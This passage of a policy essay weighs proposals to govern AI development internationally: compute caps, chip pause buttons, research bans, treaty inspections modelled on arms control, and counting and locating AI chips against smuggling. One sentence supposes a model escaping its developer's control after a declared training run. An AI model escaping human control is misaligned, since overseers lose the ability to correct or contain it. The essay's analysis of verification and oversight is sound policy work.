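Alexander also argues that Americans already accept worse surveillance. Banks monitor small payments, and OpenAI staff debated whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police months before that user killed eight people in Canada. He says the Trump administration quietly introduced identity checks on chip buyers and their customers in January 2026, and that nobody complained of dystopia. But by his own account, those checks were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, so they are narrower than a register of nearly all AI chips. An Astral Codex Ten reader replied that the existing surveillance is bad too and that he didn't want more.

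Alexander's argument rests on the claim that dangerous training needs rare hardware. An H100 chip costs up to $40,000, so phones don't contain them. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise in secret. But he concedes that this protection weakens as ordinary hardware becomes more plentiful. If production were heading for about twice the current level, which he expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, Plan A would have governments cap and tax devices, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they can't train AI.

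Those rules would not require a licence for a laptop, and no inspector would look at what was on it. But the manufacturer would decide what the owner may compute. The same reader, who had built a home computer from old server parts, especially feared this. Such locks can also fail. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card designed to mine cryptocurrency slowly, and within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit.

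Better algorithms would weaken the protection even if production stayed flat. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a model that needs 5–10% of the world's devices would need only 0.02–0.04% of them five years later. They warn that if this continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. In effect, their research restrictions would limit what thousands or tens of thousands of specialists may work on so that governments never have a reason to monitor everybody's laptop.

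### Control over who may compute

A government could use these controls to do a lot of harm without reading anyone's messages. Under the pause-button proposal, some chips would stop working unless the regulator kept issuing new codes. A regulator who can refuse codes to everyone can also refuse them to one university, one foreign country or the cloud company that serves an opposition party. Buterin, as Zvi quotes him, thinks people pay too little attention to whether a pause button stops everyone or only chosen targets. He prefers Plan A's version, because a country that used it would set off a worldwide shutdown and suffer along with its rival. A switch that lets its holder cut off chosen enemies and carry on computing would concentrate far more power.

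The quotas would also be valuable enough to fight over. In the *plan a by ai 2040* scenario, governments confine AI-run industry to special zones, monitored like data centres, and cap the number of robots. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Together the permits are worth about $16 trillion, around half of current annual American output, and officials would decide how to distribute them. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what would stop whoever sets the limits from creating scarcity for their own profit. The same reader doubted that immigration agents, if given a bigger budget and sent to hunt for illegal data centres, would take much care to avoid mistakes.

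Another reader there quoted *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually. They argue that keeping AI under the control of a few might help contain a superintelligence but worsens the more ordinary dangers by giving those few more power.

Supporters reply that power will concentrate anyway if governments do nothing. Scher and colleagues expect that without an agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence, which would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. To limit abuse, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Plan A would spread AI more widely. Alexander reports its forecast that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

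He also admits that a government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it. A commenter on the critique of the deal argued more generally that any plan that restrains the governments carrying it out has a nearly identical version without the restraint, which those governments have good reason to prefer. Plan A answers that the same is true of every alternative. That is a fair point about a race between companies, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a plan that creates new instruments of control and one that doesn't.

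### The end of new open-weight models

From 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models. Nobody would search people's computers for the old ones, so the ban would involve no surveillance, but Alexander considers it a real loss of freedom. Anyone with enough hardware can run a published model privately, change it, and keep using it even if the developer or a government turns against them. As the old models fall behind, people who want good AI would have to use a service in a monitored data centre. The ban would therefore slowly remove the main way to avoid the surveillance that critics worry about.

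Alexander gives two reasons why the loss may be smaller than it looks. Recent open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and if the cost reaches $10 billion by 2030, companies may no longer want to give the models away. Governments may also ban open-weight models anyway, because a developer can't withdraw a published model or add safeguards to every copy. He expects open-weight models to match Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

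As a substitute, Plan A would make companies publish their research, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. This would give customers a choice of suppliers in different countries, although Alexander notes that foreign companies nearly always obey when the US government tells them to block American users. Publication would do much less for an individual who wants to run a model at home, since a training method is useless without a data centre. One of the plan's authors has said that Plan A would still work without the ban, so the ban is an obvious part to bargain away.

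### Limits on research and publication

Scher and colleagues write that they dislike the ban they propose on certain AI research but see no other way to prevent superintelligence. They hope it would do negligible damage outside AI, though they accept that it might have to be broad within the field. Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic quoted by Zvi, objects to giving up property rights and ceding power to new institutions without a very clear picture of both the risks and the solutions. Research bans make that picture harder to get, because outsiders need research to judge whether the danger is as great as officials say.

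American law would probably be an obstacle. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the constitution's protection of free speech covers computer source code. The government has struggled to enforce secrecy even about nuclear weapons, the obvious precedent. In 1979 it got a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case six months later after a newspaper printed similar information. Bostrom quotes the article's author, Howard Morland, who thought letting a few experts declare topics off-limits helped the nuclear establishment avoid scrutiny.

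Plan A raises nearly the opposite objection, because it would require companies to publish. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author assesses AI risks for a living, outsiders would see roughly everything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. The blog supports the idea but says governments would have to force companies to essentially wipe out some very valuable intellectual property. Shareholders would bear most of that loss, whereas under MIRI's rules scientists would lose the freedom to pursue an idea and tell others about it.

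### How chemical weapons inspectors treat private firms

Inspectors have visited private companies for decades under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Many ordinary products, from pesticides to plastics, involve chemicals that could also be used in weapons, so inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) need to see commercial plants. They carry out about 240 such inspections in a normal year.

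The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how much inspectors can see. For chemicals in its middle category of risk, the host country gets at least 48 hours' notice and the inspection may last up to 96 hours. For the least restricted category, the notice is 120 hours and the inspection may last no more than 24. The OPCW, which carries out the inspections, may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave.

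The United States added protections of its own in a 1998 law. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant from a judge or another authorised official. That warrant is easier to get than a criminal search warrant, because the government only has to show that it chose the plant under the treaty's rules, not that anyone has broken the law. When another country accuses a plant of cheating and demands a "challenge inspection", the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause if the owner doesn't consent. The law exempts companies' confidential information from public records requests, and an official who deliberately leaks it can go to prison for up to five years.

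Similar rules would suit chip factories and the physical side of data centres very well. They would answer much of Naam's complaint about searches, since a judge would stand between the inspector and the company. They would protect data centres' customers less. In a challenge inspection, a company may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off its computers, which is reasonable when the inspectors are looking for nerve gas. But inspectors can't find out what an AI chip is computing if the computers are logged off.

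The American law also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security. That protects secrets, but if other countries did the same, none could be sure of inspecting the sites they most suspected. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, so nobody knows what would happen after a refusal. Under an AI agreement, the question would arise much sooner, because the data centres that rivals most want to inspect are likely to be doing military and intelligence work.

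## The case for limited monitoring between rivals

The IAEA's methods offer little help with military and intelligence data centres, because the agency mainly inspects civilian plants. The United States and the Soviet Union, however, checked each other's weapons for decades under treaties they negotiated between themselves. Some specialists would draw on that experience for a more limited arrangement than MIRI or Plan A proposes. The United States and China would start by warning each other of large training runs, without a worldwide regime or a limit on what either may build.

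### Safeguards and arms control

Safeguards check the civilian programme inside one country. In arms control, two or more states agree to something, such as a limit on missiles, and each wants to know whether the others are complying. Panda and McKeon observe that people writing about AI often confuse the two. The distinction matters because IAEA inspections largely exempt the nuclear powers, whereas the United States and China would be the main countries inspected under any serious AI agreement.

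Arms control takes different forms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 put American and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile sites, while the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely at a distance.

Panda and McKeon advise negotiators not to plan around the worst case. When governments don't know what a rival has, they tend to assume the worst and suffer for it. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. Modest monitoring can prevent such mistakes even if it would miss some cheating.

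They also call definitions "really annoying (and critical)". An agreement on training runs would have to settle whether a run that stops for a month and resumes counts as one run or two, and whether three companies that each train part of a model have done one run together.

They also advise starting the technical work before the politics look promising, and propose an exchange between verification experts. The article opens with a photograph of American and Soviet flags flying together over the Nevada Test Site during the first of two Joint Verification Experiments. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American underground explosion there, and a month later Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting such tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States doubted it could measure Soviet tests accurately enough from afar. The Americans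 wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Both sides ratified the treaty in 1990, with new rules for measurement. The experiments are good evidence that rivals can test their methods together, but they came during a thaw, concerned a treaty that already existed, and did more to remove a technical objection than to create the will to agree.

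### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Rivals could often save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in.

They explain that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also sees how the base is laid out, which would help in an attack. More access therefore improves the chance of detection but also makes the inspected state more vulnerable. A workable deal must give inspectors a good chance of catching a violation without revealing so much that their government would rather attack or race ahead than keep the deal.

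Coe and Vaynman set this out as a bargaining model. Leaving aside the discount they apply to future gains, a state will refrain from arming in secret if

[λ + d(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success gains the state G. The right-hand side is the expected profit from cheating. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, and the other side can offer up to that amount as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapon, or if it fails and inspectors detect it, which they do with probability d.

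Suppose k is 1, S is 10, λ is 10% and G is 50. Cheating is then worth 4, and inspectors can deter it with a 33% chance of detection. If the weapon is worth 100 instead, they need about 89%. Suppose also that any access giving more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack attractive. The two sides can then agree on inspections for the weapon worth 50, with a detection chance between 33% and 60%, but not for the weapon worth 100, although both would gain from a deal. If inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always agree by allowing enough access, however valuable the weapon.

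The historical evidence fits quite well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because those limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", as the head of its navy ministry described its depleted military stocks.

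Iraq, a more disturbing example, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed them to protect himself. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while supporting plots against him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

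The INF talks succeeded after negotiators narrowed the inspections. The United States first proposed access "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The later plan gave inspectors access to one missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. The post *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the same in Utah.

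The arms races in the study account for about 40% of military spending over two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and a government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can always cite secrecy as its objection. Some earlier scholars, including Nancy Gallagher, put more of the blame on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics are hard to satisfy because inspections strict enough to reassure them would be too dangerous to accept.

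### Three inspections or seven

In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Experts from both sides had met for two months that summer and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a ban, with inspections if needed. But instruments couldn't always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the two sides argued for years over how many visits to allow. The figures below come from TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology* and from the leaders' letters.

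| Date | Washington asked for, per year | Moscow offered, per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12–20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered precautions to keep inspectors from spying as they travelled, but admitted that he didn't fully understand why inspections were so difficult for Moscow. Khrushchev also thought that an American negotiator, at a meeting without an interpreter, had offered two to four inspections, while the negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten.

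In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve", and raised the idea of a quota spread over several years (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). But Moscow wanted to fix the number before discussing how inspections would work, and the West wanted to discuss that first. By July, Khrushchev would accept no inspections at all. Instead, the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside, and went on testing underground for decades.

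Seismology couldn't have settled how many inspections to allow. If instruments left 70 tremors a year unexplained, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 20% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections and a 42% chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors. A 20% risk of exposure might deter a cautious government, but a nervous rival might not be satisfied with 42%. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats both three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

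### Declaring large training runs

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, uses the test ban talks to examine a possible agreement on AI. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set number of FLOP on the chips the agreement covers, and accept monitoring of it. Failing to do either would be a violation, but the agreement would not limit how large a run could be.

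National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A secretariat under joint control would receive a narrow selection of the records and compare it with chip inventories and data from other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it could request supervised access. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. Daley acknowledges that a real system would also need help from other countries with relevant chips and cloud services.

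Daley doesn't propose a threshold. If it were 10²⁵ FLOP, an American company would have to declare the 130-day run on 20,000 H100s described earlier. China would have more than four months to prepare, perhaps by strengthening its cyber defences or asking for talks, but couldn't veto the run as it could under MIRI's agreement. An undeclared run on the same cluster would cross the threshold after about two weeks. To give China any warning, the secretariat would need to notice the run during training, before the model was finished and copied.

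Daley defends monitoring training compute in the near term but doesn't expect it to stay useful. Algorithms are improving, which worries MIRI's drafters, and some models also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer, with no new training run to declare.

### How the problems feed one another

Daley's three warnings concern secrets, AI-assisted spying and the politics of doubt. To confirm the size of a training run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how civilian uses complicate arms control. Daley borrows its contrast between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a biological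 weapon. He places data centres between the two because they are large and visible, but permitted and secret work may share the same chips.

Better analysis of monitoring data helps both inspectors and spies. Software that can find a hidden training run might also reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, or how often a country's chips break down. A government handing over records has to consider what future AI systems could extract from them, as well as what present ones can.

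Politicians then have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. Daley draws on Gallagher's history of the test ban, in which opponents stressed that a country could muffle a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. This could work, but would be difficult and might leave other traces. Governments have accepted incomplete checks when they wanted a treaty. As IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* points out, American and Russian inspectors saw only part of each other's arsenals under New START.

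Suppose China worries about what its chip records reveal and agrees to provide only monthly totals. American analysts can no longer rule out that a Chinese company has split a forbidden training run into several small ones. Senators who dislike the deal cite this risk and demand daily records. Beijing takes the demand as proof that Washington wants to spy, and offers even less. Daley thinks better AI could speed up this cycle, because it makes both evasion and spying easier.

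The INF talks suggest that the cycle can also run in reverse, since narrower inspections made agreement easier. Daley wants similarly narrow monitoring for AI, with records that confirm compliance and reveal as little else as possible. He calls it conjecture that this can work against a hostile state. He also proposes that a trusted panel test claims of cheating and publish how uncertain its results are. Joint trials could begin before a treaty, perhaps unofficially. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Daley says methods for AI are needed sooner than that.

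### When a warning is worth having

Daley's bargain makes sense if both countries expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent. The harm from being surprised, such as having to rush to catch up, must also outweigh whatever a government could gain by hiding its work. Daley assumes these conditions without trying to show that they hold.

A leader who expects a lasting advantage would refuse limited monitoring. Suppose American officials believe that a six-month lead will let their models design better successors so quickly that China never catches up. If they declare the decisive run, China has time to speed up its own work, steal the model or sabotage the data centre. China would welcome the declaration for the same reasons. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and a president who takes that literally has little reason to give advance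 notice.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the weaker side can sometimes persuade the stronger side to hold back by offering concessions, provided that monitoring doesn't itself endanger anyone. That would be harder with AI, because a country that holds back today may have lost its lead by the time the concessions stop and it needs to act on its threat to resume the race.

If governments won't agree even to declarations, they can try confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and usually involve no verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) gives the example of the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year their talks on a full test ban failed. A hotline exposes few secrets, and the United States and China have already agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. But governments can easily abandon such measures,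 as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

### The objection that only a cap would help

Anyone who thinks the main danger is superintelligence itself will find warnings inadequate. If MIRI is right that building it with present methods would probably end in catastrophe, it makes little difference whether the builder declared the project. Declarations might even make the race worse, since each government would know when its rival had started a bigger training run and could feel obliged to match it. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, wants verification to let the two countries control the pace of development, which requires them to agree on that pace as well as on sharing information.

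The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, also objects to caps, but from an opposing position. It says treating AI as a weapon that governments can count and limit is a mistake, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the competition is over chips, factories, talent and energy.

Warnings can help keep one government from misjudging another. A country that wrongly believes its rival is about to achieve superintelligence might cut safety testing or attack a data centre, and reliable declarations could make that less likely. They would not help if a model escaped its developer's control after a properly declared training run.

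A warning system would still provide much of what a cap needs, including chip inventories, training records and experienced inspectors. But a government that joined because there was no limit might leave when somebody proposed one. A cap would probably also need closer inspection. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb matters less when both sides have many. By the same reasoning, if neither country may build superintelligence, a single undetected project could be decisive, so each would want far more access to the other's data centres than an exchange of warnings requires.

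## Can the world's AI chips be counted?

An exchange of warnings and a strict cap would both start from a list of the chips each country holds. Chips should be easier to count than plutonium, since they come in whole units with serial numbers, while plutonium can stick to the inside of pipes. Yet even the United States loses track of chips that American companies design. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

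### What would go into an inventory

The nuclear material balance carries over almost unchanged, with chips made or imported as the receipts and chips exported or scrapped as the shipments.

The same calculation can be done for a single company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Measurement error might explain such a gap in a plutonium count, but it can hardly explain this one. The gap still doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips could have been in a warehouse or on their way to another site. Epoch's model allows for the chance that none went to China.

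Factory output is the best place to start counting chips that have not yet been made. Each chip needs fast memory, which other companies make, so inspectors can check one firm's figures against another's. An H100 carries five stacks of memory. If memory makers shipped five million stacks for H100s and the chip factory reported only 800,000 chips, a million stacks would be unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a public database of estimates of how much memory, packaging and advanced circuitry the leading designers use. Rejected chips are a weak point, because every factory discards faulty chips and a dishonest one could report good chips as faulty.

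Sales records cover chips that have already left the factory. Outsiders can't see most of these records, so they have to estimate sales from other information. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch estimates AMD's sales by dividing revenue by price, although AMD rarely says how much of its revenue comes from AI chips and the price of one model could be from $10,000 to $15,000. For Amazon's own chips, Epoch starts from two data centres that hold about 1.3 million of them and guesses that this is around half the total. Inspectors with access to the companies' books wouldn't need to guess. But the books show only the first buyer, often a server maker, and the chips may change hands several times after that.

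Customs data don't count AI chips separately, because the international product codes group them with ordinary processors and computers, according to World Trade Atlas, a trade-data site. Comparing two countries' records can still point to possible smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

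Owners would also have to declare the chips they hold. It helps that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But even if those five declared every chip, inspectors would have to find about 95% of everyone else's to reach 98.5% overall. Public information is not enough for that. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count, places about 461,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) in known clusters, but Nvidia says it has sold around four million.

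The last step is for inspectors to visit data centres and count the chips. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips, of which 1,500 are dummies. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who test 153 chips at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy. They would need to make each sampled chip do some work, because reading its label isn't enough. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a Californian server maker, with diverting Nvidia chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the group filled storage sites with thousands of fake servers and moved serial-number labels onto them to satisfy auditors.

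Falsely reporting chips as destroyed is a less noticeable way to cheat. If 3% of a country's chips fail or are retired each year, owners who falsely report half of those as destroyed can remove 1.5% of the country's stock from the records in a year. MIRI's rule that a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction is meant to prevent this.

### How many chips are in the missing 1.5%

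Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, this assumes that most chips are in data centres that are too large and use too much power to hide, and that sales records would lead to nearly all the others.

How many chips that leaves depends on the size of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that data to January 2026. In April, Epoch described 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 15 million of the 22 million were new that year. Epoch's *AI chips* puts the growth in new capacity at about 2.5 times a year. If that held through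 2026, the year's sales would add another 37 million.

| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Untraced 1.5% | Power at 1.4 kW each, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million (Epoch AI, published January 2026) | 225,000 | 315 MW |
| 22 million (end of 2025, implied by Epoch AI in April 2026) | 330,000 | 460 MW |
| 59 million (end of 2026, if growth continues) | 885,000 | 1,240 MW |

The power figures are for actual H100s, and newer chips do the same work with less electricity. The Decoder reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents need a little over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kW each. A government hiding chips would presumably choose new ones, and could run 330,000 H100-equivalents on perhaps 230 MW.

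Because the stock of AI chips is growing quickly, chips that go missing now will be a small part of it in a few years if inspectors gain access to the factories soon. But each year of delay adds more untracked chips than all previous years combined.

The 98.5% is a forecast of how well two governments would do under an agreement that doesn't exist, and the AI Futures Project presents it as uncertain. The project assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that American officials respond competently. Under those assumptions, it gives an 80% chance that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. Team members had different intuitions about this range, and they list secret projects among the subjects that most need further research.

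Astral Codex Ten says at one point that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be under inspection, but the project's range is a share of the world's chips. Epoch estimates from customs records that only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. If China hid 1.4% of the world's compute, it would be hiding about a seventh of its own. That may be tolerable, since what counts in a race is how the hidden stock compares with everybody else's, but a president told that inspectors can see 98.5% of China's chips would be badly misinformed.

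### What has already gone missing

Smuggling gives the best evidence of how well anyone tracks chips today, and it isn't encouraging. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and about 3% of the world's stock, twice the 1.5% that Plan A expects to miss.

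Epoch estimated the number in two ways. The first was to add up the smuggled chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of that. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The adjustment for undetected smuggling is mostly guesswork. Epoch assumes that investigators have noticed about a quarter of the smuggling, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The second way was to multiply the number of dealers in China, perhaps 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from a couple of hundred to 12,000. The first method gives a middle estimate of 530,000 and the second 700,000. These agree fairly well, although both methods depend on some of the same journalism.

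The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The smuggling methods in these prosecutions are ordinary. In 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a case in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. The same year, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with exporting 400 older Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a firm that had never sold any property. The Supermicro case is much larger, involving $2.5 billion worth of servers that went to a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the company couldn't have stored or used that many. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, though Epoch reads other passages as implying that at least half of the total did. More than 8,000 chips worth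 $300 million also went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to a Bloomberg report cited by AI Frontiers.

Researchers who search public records find far less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of Chinese university purchases. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

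Plan A's supporters reasonably answer that today's smugglers are evading a small, overstretched American office that gets no help from Beijing. Under a deal, both governments would search, with access to every company's books. Epoch also notes that catching a smuggler late still helps the count, because the investigation uncovers earlier shipments. But that helps only if China wants the chips found. If it chose to leave smuggled chips off its declaration, American inspectors would have to rely on an estimate whose low and high ends differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about 6% of the world's stock at the time.

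### The chips China makes for itself

American sales records can't be used to count the chips that China designs and makes, most of which are Huawei's Ascend processors. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced about 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' official ratings, which may overstate their performance.

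You and colleagues estimated that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, relying on the most detailed of several analysts' estimates. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. At Epoch's conversion rate, the difference is around 400,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the whole untraced 1.5% at the end of 2025. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the department may have left out Ascends with foreign parts. Until recently, Huawei got many of its processor dies from TSMC and its memory from foreign suppliers.

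That dependence gives inspectors something to check, because the memory makers and TSMC know what they sold. It also limits Huawei's production, which keeps the counting problem small for now. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Estimates for existing Chinese computers are much less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charts known AI clusters by country, treats its Chinese numbers as a lower bound because little information is public.

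Inspectors could watch new Huawei Ascend chips leave the factory if China let them in. For chips already made, they would have to estimate past production from wafer orders, memory purchases and factory logs, much as nuclear archaeology estimates past production of plutonium and enriched uranium.

### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification would let inspectors check on a chip without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and returns it, and the server times the reply. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

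Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 100 km of distance. A careful regulator would allow 150 km, because a radio link is faster than fibre. If a chip that should be in Singapore answers a server there within 8 milliseconds, the 150 km allowance puts it at most 1,200 km away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is over 1,900 km away. Anyone trying to cheat can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further.

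Cables take detours and routers add delays, so the method is far less precise than GPS. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judges it precise enough for export controls and much harder to fake than GPS. It works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a reply that takes three milliseconds to reach a server there could have come from either side of the border.

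Cheaters would therefore try to extract the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting it the main security issue. Anyone who extracts the key can use an ordinary computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip that is now in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also keep the chip off the internet. Inspectors would notice that it had stopped responding, but a chip could also stop responding because it was broken, in storage or running in a secure facility with no outside connection. Chips that haven't been updated can't respond at all.

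IAPS concluded that a version using only software would be feasible and relatively cheap. In December 2025, Nvidia said it was developing optional software that could show customers where their chips were. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more guarded. It compares possible methods by how easily a regulator can verify the result and by how accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It rates timed signals above other remote methods, including video inspections and asking owners to mail in chips. Timed signals also cost less than visits when there are many chips. CSET recommends a central system run by an independent operator, with inspectors following up suspicious results. It also recommends that one body remain responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it is resold.

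CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention. CSET was assessing how the method could help BIS catch smugglers. A treaty inspector would face a government with its own chip laboratories, which might extract thousands of keys. Timed signals would therefore be weaker evidence for a treaty inspector than CSET's assessment suggests.

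Tech Policy Press published a broader objection, that tracking chips in real time isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little, since a chip in Singapore might be serving a company with ties to China. The objection about feasibility applies poorly to occasional check-ins, which don't follow a chip continuously. The objection about location is right, but an inventory only has to establish where the chips are, and finding out what they are doing is a separate task.

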